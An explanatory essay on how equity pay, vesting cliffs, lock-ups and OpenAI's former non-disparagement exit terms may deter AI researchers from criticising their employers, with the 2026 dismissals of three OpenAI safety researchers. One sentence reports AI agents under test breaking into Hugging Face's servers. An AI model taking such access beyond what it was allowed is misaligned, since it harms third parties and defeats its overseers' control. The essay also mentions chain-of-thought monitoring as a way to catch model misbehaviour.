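# Equity, exit terms and conflicts of interest among AI researchers

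## How AI researchers come to own shares

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), pay their researchers largely in equity. Equity is part-ownership of the company, held as shares or as rights to receive or buy shares. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over safety and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity became his, though he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. His case raises the question of whether someone can warn the public about AI companies while owning part of one.

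OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. Equilar, a firm that analyses pay, put that at about 34 times the average for 18 large technology companies in the year before they went public. How much of a grant a researcher can keep, sell or lose depends on how far along it is, and getting from job offer to cash can take many years.

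### From job offer to vesting

A grant starts as a line in an offer letter that gives a number of stock options or restricted stock units (RSUs) and the number of years it takes to earn them. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the company grants the option. An RSU is a promise to deliver a share once stated conditions are met, usually that the employee has worked at the company for a set time. On the first day of work, a new employee owns no shares and would usually keep nothing from the grant if they left.

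Granted equity becomes the employee's own through vesting, usually in instalments over four years. An employee who leaves partway keeps the vested equity and normally loses the unvested equity. Many companies also set a vesting cliff, an initial period during which nothing vests. Under the usual one-year cliff, the first quarter of the grant vests all at once at the end of the year, as Peter Walker of the equity-management firm Carta describes in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (2025).

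Some arithmetic makes the cliff's effect plain. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, a personal-finance guide, uses an award of 20,000 shares over four years. Suppose that it vests in equal monthly portions, about 417 shares each, and that any cliff only delays the early portions. Someone who resigns would then leave with this many shares:

| Months served | 12-month cliff | 6-month cliff | No cliff |
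|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1,667 |
| 6 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 11 | 0 | 4,583 | 4,583 |
| 12 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 24 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 48 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The difference is all in the first year. With a 12-month cliff, completing the twelfth month vests 5,000 shares, and each later month vests about 417. Coxon told Mills that he had served four months at a company with a six-month cliff, so he belongs in the top row.

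AI companies have been shortening the vesting cliff, the time a new employee must work before receiving any shares. Twelve months is the industry standard, but OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would drop the rule altogether, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change that summer. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that new employees should feel free to take risks, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Under a cliff, a new hire whose project fails may lose the job before the first shares arrive. Competition for staff probably explains more of the change. Without a cliff, a new hire who resigns in month four keeps some equity. Walker doubts that startups in general will follow.

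Employees normally keep their vested equity when they leave. The exception is a clawback, in which a company takes back vested equity, if the contracts the employee signed allow it. Terms also differ between employees. OpenAI's hiring materials mention both RSUs and options but don't set out a standard package, so what a person owns depends on their individual grant agreement.

### Options, RSUs and tax

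An employee with vested options doesn't own the shares until she exercises the options by paying a fixed price, called the strike price, for each share. In SmartAsset's example, the strike price is $10 and a share is now worth $50. An employee who exercises 5,000 of these options pays $50,000 for shares worth $250,000 on paper. The $200,000 difference is called the spread.

In the United States, exercising a stock option can create an immediate tax bill based on the spread between the exercise price and the shares' current value. For a non-qualified stock option, the spread generally counts as pay in the year of exercise. For an incentive stock option, which gets more favorable tax treatment, exercise can instead trigger the alternative minimum tax, a parallel tax calculation, and a later sale may qualify for capital gains treatment. Because a private company's shares have no market price,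 their value is usually set by an appraisal, called a Section 409A valuation after a part of the US tax code. An employee may therefore owe tax on a gain that she has no way to collect. If she waits to exercise and the company does well, the spread and the tax on it grow. If she exercises and the company then does badly, she can lose what she paid for the shares after paying tax on a gain she never receives. Options also expire, and a grant agreement may set an earlier deadline for someone who leaves.

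RSUs have no strike price, so the employee pays nothing for the share, and the tax is generally due when the company delivers it. If time served were the only condition, staff at a private company would owe tax every few months on shares they couldn't sell, so private companies commonly add a second condition. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that Anthropic's RSUs required service, over four years in most cases, and an effective registration statement for its stock market listing. Until the statement took effect, an employee could serve the full time without receiving any shares from those units. In June 2026 Anthropic's accounts showed no expense for them, because the company did not yet treat the listing as probable. At a private company, "vested" can therefore mean either that the time has passed or that every condition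 has been met, and an RSU holder has a share only in the second case.

An option's value also responds more sharply than an RSU's to changes in the share price. If the $50 share falls to $30, an RSU loses 40% of its value, while an option with a $10 strike price falls from $40 to $20 and loses half. At $10, the RSU is still worth $10, but exercising the option would gain nothing. Options that a company granted late, at a high strike price, therefore make their holder's wealth more sensitive to the next change in valuation. The difference is very small for early employees, whose strike prices are low. Anthropic's outstanding options had an average strike price of $2.89, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The company later listed at $83, a price at which such an option behaves almost like a share.

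### Turning shares into cash

An employee becomes a shareholder once she exercises her options or receives the shares behind her RSUs. At a private company, this can leave her with valuable shares that she cannot sell. There is no exchange on which to find a buyer, and the company may have to approve the sale. In February 2026, nine months before its listing, Anthropic (2026) warned that any sale of its stock without its board's approval was void and that it would not recognise the buyer as a stockholder. According to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026), most startups require such approval for common stock, often together with a right of first refusal, which typically lets the company or its investors buy the shares by matching an outsider's offer. Anthropic's warning named eight online platforms that arrange sales of private shares. Two of them, Hiive and Forge,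 replied that they handle only transfers that the issuing company has approved.

Employees of a private company usually sell their shares through a tender offer, an organised sale in which shareholders may sell some of their holdings at a set price. Anthropic completed one in April 2026, open to selected shareholders, including current and former employees. Sellers received $25.91 a share, less than a third of the price at the company's listing in November. This looks like a bad bargain only in hindsight, because in April they were offered a certain sum for shares that had no market, and employees who declined had no assurance of another chance to sell. Because the company helps arrange these sales, a former employee with fully vested shares may still depend on its goodwill to sell them.

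A listing, or initial public offering (IPO), removes that dependence by creating a public market. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, confirms that its ordinary Class A shares had no public market beforehand. But employees can seldom sell everything on the first day, because a lock-up restricts insiders' sales for a period after the listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains that this is meant to keep insiders from flooding the market and pushing down the price.

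Anthropic's lock-up let eligible employees sell 10% of the shares it covered on the first trading day, 19 November 2026, and lets them sell a further 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. After that, most staff have to use a preset trading plan, called a 10b5-1 plan after the American rule behind it. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, the employee commits in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date, then waits at least 30 days before selling, or 60 for many Anthropic staff. These plans reduce the risk of insider trading, but they also prevent an employee who loses confidence in the company from selling the rest of her shares immediately.

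At this point, the holder's remaining risk is a fall in the share price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, reached $115 and closed their first day 17.1% above the $83 offer price. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that they fell by as much as 10% before the market opened the next morning, on fears that insiders would sell. An employee who could sell a tenth of her locked-up shares had to keep the rest through these price swings.

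### What a conflict of interest is

A researcher at any of these stages has a financial stake in a company whose products she may have to judge. This can create a conflict of interest, a situation in which a private interest could sway a professional judgement, whether or not it does. The philosopher Michael Davis gives a more exact definition, which Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) apply to research on language technology in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*. On Davis's account, a person has a conflict of interest when she is in a relationship that requires her to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and has an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable than normal.

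A researcher who owns shares in her company may be asked to test a new model for dangerous abilities and advise on its release. Her primary duty is to do honest research and give honest advice, but she also has a secondary interest in money, since a delayed release may lower the value of her shares. She has a conflict of interest from the day she accepts the task, even if she goes on to write a very critical evaluation. A cook in the company canteen with just as many shares has no such conflict, because nobody relies on his judgement of the model.

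It is less obvious whether a researcher who has resigned can have a conflict of interest in this sense, since she no longer advises the company and the public never hired her. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, concede that a universal definition is hard to find and tie the idea to institutional roles and professional responsibilities, which she may have given up. Still, an expert who warns the public that a technology may kill them is asking people to rely on her judgement where they cannot check it. That seems close enough to the relationship Davis has in mind. Someone who disagrees could still think her shares matter in deciding how far to believe her, but would have to call the problem something other than a conflict of interest.

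A conflict of interest is a fact about a person's position, whereas misconduct is something she does, such as burying a bad result or slanting advice to protect a share price. Bosten and Kleinberg stress that having a conflict does not imply acting on it. Pointing out that a researcher owns shares is therefore not an accusation, though both speakers and listeners often take it as one.

Bias is an actual tilt in judgement. It can exist without any financial interest, as when a scientist overrates a method because she invented it. When people do have a financial interest, they may not notice that it biases them. Hagendorff and Meding cite medical studies in which physicians who reported no influence from financial incentives were in fact biased by them, and they argue that this need not reflect a lack of integrity. A researcher's statement that her shares do not affect her views is therefore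 rather weak evidence about her bias, even if she is sincere. The medical findings concern gifts, fees and company funding more than large equity grants, and they describe tendencies across many people, so they cannot show whether money has swayed a particular AI researcher.

A conflict of loyalty also puts pressure on judgement and is easy to confuse with a financial stake. It arises when a person's attachments or obligations to different people conflict. For example, a researcher may want to warn the public but also to spare friends who still work at the company. Davis counts loyalty and emotion among the interests that can create a conflict of interest, so in his broad sense a conflict of loyalty is also a conflict of interest. A researcher can end her financial stake by selling her shares, but that would not resolve a conflict of loyalty.

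The other is ideological commitment, such as a settled conviction that AI will probably destroy humanity, or that it will cure most diseases and delay costs lives. Such convictions surely shape how people read evidence. Davis's wording covers any feature of a situation that makes judgement less reliable, so it could be stretched to include them. But a conviction about AI is partly a product of the judgement in question, unlike a shareholding, which pays off for reasons unrelated to whether that judgement is right. If every strong opinion counted as a conflict of interest, nearly everyone who works on AI would have one, and the term would no longer distinguish the people with money at stake.

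AI researchers' financial interests take four main forms. Unvested equity gives researchers a reason to stay, because they lose it if they leave. Exit terms are conditions that a company attaches to a departure, such as a promise not to criticise it. Vested shares continue to rise and fall with the company's value long after a researcher leaves. Researchers who have moved between companies may also hold stakes in several developers, so bad news for one can be good news for another.

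## What unvested equity costs those who leave or speak out

A researcher with unvested equity has two financial reasons to be careful about what she says in public. She loses the unvested part if she resigns or the company dismisses her. Her shares are also worth more when the company does well, so a warning that frightened investors would cost her money even if she kept her job. The first reason ends once all her equity has vested, but the second lasts as long as she holds shares, which may be years after she has left.

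### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a company grants a researcher 48,000 shares, which vest at 1,000 a month over four years with a six-month cliff. The share price stays at $83, the price in Anthropic's listing. The table shows the pre-tax value of the shares she would keep and lose if she left at the end of a given month, along with a tenth of the loss.

| Months served | Kept | Lost | 10% of the loss |
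|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0 | $3,984,000 | $398,400 |
| 6 | $498,000 | $3,486,000 | $348,600 |
| 12 | $996,000 | $2,988,000 | $298,800 |
| 24 | $1,992,000 | $1,992,000 | $199,200 |
| 36 | $2,988,000 | $996,000 | $99,600 |
| 48 | $3,984,000 | $0 | $0 |

She gets nothing if she resigns at month 4, but $498,000 if she waits until month 6. Waiting therefore earns her $249,000 in equity per month, three times as much as any month after the cliff, so someone who has already decided to leave has a strong reason to wait. If she resigned at month 24, she would keep $1,992,000 and lose the same amount.

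The company may do nothing when an employee speaks out, so the expected cost is the unvested value multiplied by the chance of dismissal that speaking out adds. At month 24, if speaking out raises that chance by 10 percentage points, the expected cost is $199,200.

This rough calculation understates her loss in some ways and overstates it in others. A 10% chance of losing almost $2 million is worse for most people than a certain loss of $199,200, especially if the grant is most of what they own. The calculation also leaves out salary, and the smaller awards and missed promotions that a critic might face without being dismissed. But unvested equity is pay for work she hasn't done yet. If she leaves, she can spend those two years working for someone else, so her loss is the difference between the old grant and whatever she earns instead.

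The same example allows a rough comparison of the two effects. At month 24 she owns 24,000 shares and expects another 24,000. If her warning lowered the share price by 1%, those 48,000 shares would lose $39,840 in value. A 5% drop would cost her $199,200. Mint put Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others may still receive, and 5% of that is $75 billion. Very few researchers can expect to change a company's value that much by themselves. For most people still in the job, the risk of dismissal probably matters more than any effect on the share price. After they resign, only the effect on the share price remains, unless the company can also take back vested equity.

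### Why the loss grows when the company does well

An equity grant is usually for a fixed number of shares, so leaving before they vest costs more as the share price rises. At the price of Anthropic's April 2026 tender offer, $25.91 a share, 24,000 unvested shares were worth $621,840. At the listing price seven months later, they were worth $1,992,000. An employee who joined when the price was low is in effect earning far more per month than any new employer would pay for her skills. This excess keeps her from leaving, and it shrinks if the price falls.

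The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that holders of Anthropic's stock options had $119 billion of paper gains on 30 September 2026, of which about $73 billion had vested, leaving about $46 billion unvested. Divided evenly among the roughly 5,300 people who worked there at the time, the unvested gains would come to about $8.7 million each. The real distribution is certainly uneven, since options granted through 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents and many later hires hold RSUs instead. The $46 billion does not include those RSUs, for which NDTV Profit gives $23.7 billion of accounting expense still to be recognised, a figure that does not change with the current share price.

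Many companies grant employees more equity every year, so the amount they would forfeit by leaving doesn't fall to zero after four years, as it would with a single grant. At Meta, these yearly awards typically vest every quarter over four years, according to Techeconomy. Suppose the invented researcher received 12,000 new shares each year on these terms. Eventually, she would have 30,000 unvested shares just after each award and 18,000 just before the next. At $83 a share, leaving would then always mean forfeiting at least $1,494,000.

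### Replacement grants from rivals

A rival developer can offset the loss with its own grant. If the researcher at month 24 moves to a company that gives her $1,992,000 in new shares, she is no poorer on paper, although she is bound again until the new shares vest. If she leaves for a university, a charity or a government agency, nobody replaces what she forfeits. Unvested equity therefore ties researchers to the industry more tightly than to any one company. A researcher who thinks her employer is careless can move to a developer she trusts more and lose little, but one who leaves the industry because she has concluded that no company should be building these systems loses all her unvested equity.

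Rival offers are common, at least for the best-known people. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) cites pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for some researchers, along with favourable vesting terms. Over one year, 60% of the researchers who left Google DeepMind went to three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent*.

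Money was only part of the reason staff left. The current and former DeepMind staff who spoke to Fortune (2026) in August mentioned cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public, but also low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. Large payments don't reliably keep people. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind today's language models, and part of his start-up's team. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that he left for OpenAI in June 2026.

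Employers use retention grants to stop researchers from joining competitors. Victor reports in *Google's Defense Against OpenAI Talent Grab* that when OpenAI was courting DeepMind researchers with multimillion-dollar packages, Google gave selected staff restricted stock worth up to millions of dollars each. Such grants also raise the cost of speaking out, because researchers would forfeit a larger balance if the company dismissed them. Other developers may be less eager to hire a researcher who has publicly attacked one of them, so she can't count on a replacement grant.

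### Vesting terms at five companies

How much a researcher could lose depends on her employer's terms, which are only partly public. OpenAI shortened its vesting cliff and then dropped it, though Nusca and Bloomberg both take this from a single Wall Street Journal article that relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Jacob Coxon told Mills that Anthropic has a six-month cliff, and the company's listing documents describe the four-year schedule. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Meta had offered AI researchers large packages with accelerated vesting, which let them turn equity into cash, sometimes within months. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that Meta had meanwhile reduced yearly awards for most of its staff. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO* (2026) reported that SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, brought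 forward a vesting date for its employees shortly before its listing.

| Company | Cliff | Later vesting | Changes in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | No standard schedule public | Cliff cut from 12 months to six in April 2025, dropped in December 2025 |
| Anthropic | Six months | Four years for most RSUs | The listing in November 2026 met the second condition on RSUs |
| Google DeepMind | Not public | Accelerated for some researchers | Not public |
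| Meta | Not public | Quarterly over four years for yearly awards; accelerated for some researchers | Yearly awards down about 10% in 2025 and about 5% in 2026 |
| xAI | Shortened or dropped; reports do not say which | Not public | Cliff changed in summer 2025; SpaceX moved a vesting date from May to April 2026 |

Without a cliff, the invented researcher would have no lump sum to wait for at month 6, but from then on her position would be the same. Accelerated vesting would make a much bigger difference. If her whole grant vested in one year instead of four, she would have nothing left to forfeit from month 12. Companies offer such terms to the researchers they most want, so forfeiture may constrain the best-known people least. A junior colleague on the standard terms has more of her pay at risk and probably fewer rival offers.

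### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

The chance of dismissal is the hardest part of the calculation to estimate, and a dispute at OpenAI has probably changed how its employees see it. On 1 October 2026 the company confirmed that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the three dismissed, had all publicly expressed alarm about AI while they worked there.

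Their work brought them into contact with outsiders. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, investigate, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact. Balesni was seeking an agreement among AI companies to keep their models' "chain of thought" readable. Researchers read this reasoning, which a model writes out before it answers, to catch misbehaviour. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up.

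The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak inquiry, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies it. A week after the phone checks, OpenAI called the researchers to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

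The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. Korbak wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his job, and that it put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once.

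All three deny sharing confidential information, and in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* they call the official reasons pretexts. Balesni later sounded less sure of the motive. In a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he said part of him wished it had been just a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

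OpenAI denies that safety advocacy had anything to do with the firings. In a 9 October statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the inquiry found a breach of trust that went beyond what their letter described. It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the firings, and that it did not object to Wang's email access in itself.

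OpenAI has not said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, so outsiders cannot check the central charge. The company may have legal reasons for keeping quiet, and the researchers have reputations to protect. Explanations based on the security concern and on the researchers' safety work may both be partly true. Their safety work led them to talk to people outside the company, and the leak inquiry examined those conversations. Even if the security concern was genuine, researchers who did less safety work would have been less exposed to the inquiry.

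There is no public record of what equity Balesni and Korbak held or how much of it they lost. They joined OpenAI after publishing a paper on chain-of-thought monitoring in 2025, so they had served less than two years. If they had ordinary four-year grants, more than half of their shares would still have been unvested. With no vesting cliff, they would normally have kept the shares that had already vested. Their terms may have been different, though. Nothing in the public dispute suggests that OpenAI dismissed them to avoid giving them the remaining equity.

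For the researchers who remain, the real reason for the dismissals matters less than what they believe it was. If an employee's estimate of the chance of being dismissed for speaking out rises from 10% to 20%, the expected cost at month 24 of the invented grant doubles to $398,400. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues say they are afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter also said that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. This is second-hand evidence from people in a dispute with the company, but the fear they describe would be a reasonable response to what happened.

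### Does unvested equity keep people silent?

Some people speak out despite having unvested equity. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes what the three wrote before they lost their jobs. Balesni identified himself as an OpenAI employee and put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang had signed a petition with 1,385 others asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all staff at frontier developers. Most of these people very likely had unvested equity, so it can't silence everyone who has it. It doesn't always keep people from resigning either, since Coxon left two months before his cliff.

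The petition is weaker evidence than its many signatures make it appear. A company can dismiss one critic far more easily than several hundred, so each signatory took much less risk than an employee who criticizes their employer alone. The signatories also asked for a government policy that would bind every developer, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, both endorsed pacing after Coxon resigned. Korbak's complaint about his own employer is closer to the kind of speech that forfeiture might deter, and there are far fewer examples of such complaints.

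The motives of those who stayed silent are much harder to learn. If Wang's guess is right, about nine in ten employees did not sign. Some disagreed with the petition, some never saw it, and others may have worried about confidentiality, their careers or their friends. Some may also have worried about their unvested shares, but nobody can count them, because people who keep quiet for fear of losing money would also be afraid to say so. thezvi notes that current OpenAI staff made no comment on the dismissals, which is consistent with fear of forfeiting equity but also with ordinary caution about a colleague's personnel case.

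The timing of resignations is similarly ambiguous. Mills observes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and had presumably vested their stock. They may have waited for the money, but they may also have needed those years to become worried or to gain enough standing for anyone to listen.

A better test would compare employees who differ in how much they stand to lose but are otherwise alike. OpenAI's removal of its vesting cliff in December 2025 makes such a comparison possible. If the cliff had been silencing people, recent hires should criticise the company more often in their first six months than earlier hires did. There should be no such change at Anthropic, which kept its cliff, according to Coxon. The comparison would have to account for the Hugging Face break-in in the summer of 2026, which gave everyone more to criticise.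 It would also need hiring dates and grant terms, which the companies have but outside researchers mostly do not. If a company were willing, paying some safety staff in cash would provide another comparison.

Until someone makes such a comparison, the case for a silencing effect rests mainly on the size of the sums. A researcher who stands to lose several million dollars has an obvious reason to hesitate, and this very likely changes some people's minds, though nobody knows how often. The effect is probably strongest among recent hires on standard terms at a company whose share price has risen quickly, and weakest among famous researchers with accelerated vesting and an offer from a rival. The staff who speak publicly may therefore feel freer to do so than their colleagues.

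## Exit agreements and criticism of a former employer

Researchers who have resigned can't be fired and normally keep their vested equity, so they should be freer than current employees to criticise the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI took away most of that freedom by requiring departing employees to sign an agreement to keep equity they had already earned. The agreement included a non-disparagement clause, in which they promised not to criticise the company, even with true statements.

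### What departing OpenAI staff had to sign

OpenAI employees at the time held units in a holding company rather than ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the conditions on those units. An employee who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims, which is a promise not to sue over anything that happened before she left. If she didn't sign, her units fell to zero as of the day she left, and she had to return any money they had paid her since.

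Companies often ask for such a release, usually in return for severance pay. The Aestas rule on releases did not mention criticism, but it let OpenAI decide what release was acceptable. The form that OpenAI (2024) gave departing employees went far beyond a promise not to sue.

| Clause | What the employee accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps her vested units in return for signing |
| 5 and 6 | She gives up her legal claims against OpenAI, including claims over retaliation and whistleblowing, as far as the law allows |
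| 10 | She keeps the terms secret for ever, except from her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family |
| 11 | If OpenAI proves a breach, it can recover the units, damages and its legal fees |
| 14 | She makes no disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone, in a manner likely to harm its reputation |
| 20 | She takes disputes to private arbitration instead of court |
| 24 | She signs within seven days, or the agreement is void |

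The promise in clause 14 had no end date and no exception for true statements. It also protected OpenAI's officers, directors and investors, so she could break it by criticising Sam Altman, the chief executive, as well as by criticising a product. She could still obey a court order or exercise labour rights that no contract can remove, such as discussing working conditions with colleagues. Under clause 11, breaking the promise could put her equity at risk, even if she gave a critical interview years after signing.

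Clause 10 required a former employee to keep the agreement's terms and the amount of money confidential, and she was liable if her husband told a friend about the terms. Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that a former employee would break the agreement merely by acknowledging that it existed. The published wording doesn't go that far, but a cautious person would probably not have tested the difference. Because of this secrecy, anyone who heard a former employee say something bland about OpenAI couldn't tell whether she meant it.

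A departing employee had 60 days to deliver a release, but the one OpenAI offered expired after seven, and any other version needed OpenAI's approval. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, the company insisted on the seven days. It told another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity", according to emails reported by Vox.

OpenAI could also hurt a former employee without cancelling their units. At a private company, a tender offer may be the only chance to sell shares. The Aestas agreement let the manager, a company that Altman signed for, decide who could take part. One former employee refused to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then warned him in writing that he would be shut out of future tender offers unless he signed. He would still own his units but might be unable to sell them for years.

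The Aestas agreement also let OpenAI buy a former employee's units at any time for their fair market value, so she would lose any later growth. A harsher clause let the company cut someone's vested units to zero, mainly when OpenAI found that there was "Cause" or decided in good faith that keeping the person as a member would be materially adverse to its interests. OpenAI could stretch that second ground to cover a damaging critic, but the clause was still somewhat narrower than Vox's description, which had it covering any employee the company dismissed.

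### How the terms became public

Piper's first article appeared in Vox on 17 May 2024, days after the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign an exit agreement. Sources close to the company told her this was a change from the policy as they understood it.

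The next day Altman posted an apology. He acknowledged that the exit papers had a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 22 May Vox published the documents. Kwon had signed the exit letter, which stated plainly that employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement in April 2023, and all three signatures on its last page were his.

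Gizmodo's conclusion that the documents suggest Altman knew about the clauses goes a little too far, because chief executives sign long legal agreements that they have not read closely, and the Aestas agreement runs to more than 50 pages. But his signature shows that the power to cancel equity was part of the company's basic rules, which he had approved, and not just a mistake in some exit forms. Kwon's position is harder to defend, since the condition is one sentence in a short letter that he signed as general counsel. Vox asked how the clauses had got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly.

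According to NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce their non-disparagement and non-solicitation promises and would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. The release did not cover agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said it applied to "a majority" of past employees.

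The memo did not settle who could sell in tender offers. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. It did not say whether this included people who had refused to sign. In July a group of US senators asked the company to give up the power to exclude critics from tender offers, and OpenAI replied only that it had never cancelled vested equity and had updated its documents. It does not seem to have punished people for joining a rival. Fortune (2024) reported that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left to found Anthropic, appeared to qualify for OpenAI's tender offer late that year.

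The change still matters to people who left later. Mills reported that Jacob Coxon kept his OpenAI equity when he moved to Anthropic. His warning, posted in September 2026, was about the people building AI in general, including OpenAI. Under the old terms, he would have had to ask a lawyer whether he could lose his units over that post.

### Why a power that OpenAI never used could still deter people

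OpenAI's main defence was that it had never taken anyone's vested equity. This may well be true, but if former employees signed and then kept quiet, OpenAI had no breaches to punish. Its record is therefore consistent with OpenAI never having meant the threat, but also with the threat having frightened nearly everyone.

A departing employee's decision depended on her own estimate of the risk. Suppose she had $1.7 million in vested units and thought there was a 5% chance that OpenAI would cancel them if she refused to sign. Refusing would cost her $85,000 on average, with a small chance of losing nearly everything she owned. That would be a lot to pay to stay free to speak about the company if she didn't yet know what she wanted to say.

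OpenAI says that others refused to sign and kept their units. If she had known this, she might have thought the risk much smaller. But the secrecy clause kept those who signed from discussing the agreement with anyone except their family and advisers. Each person had to judge OpenAI's intentions from its letters and emails, which all suggested that it would cancel the units of anyone who refused. According to Vox, most former employees gave in.

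There were good legal arguments against the agreement. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was only letting the employee keep equity they had already earned. OpenAI could have answered that the equity had depended on a release from the start. This argument is stronger for the promise not to sue than for the promise not to criticise, which the original terms on releases did not mention. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

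Even a former employee with a strong legal argument had reason not to use it. Disputes went to private arbitration, where the loser generally had to pay the winner's legal fees, so someone who fought OpenAI and lost could have ended up with no equity and both sides' legal fees to pay. Because the arbitration was private, later employees would also tend to learn little from earlier disputes. OpenAI still uses arbitration in recruitment. Under its *Arbitration Agreement*, job applicants accept binding arbitration when they submit an application.

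### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast the progress of AI. When he resigned in April 2024, he told his team he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence, and he refused to sign the exit papers.

Kokotajlo first described his loss in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, started by a user called simeon_c who wanted donors to repay part of it. He wrote that the equity was hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He later put it at about $1.7 million, according to a New York Times article in the NZ Herald, while TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) gives about $2 million. If $1.7 million was 85% of the family's net worth, losing it would have left them with about $300,000.

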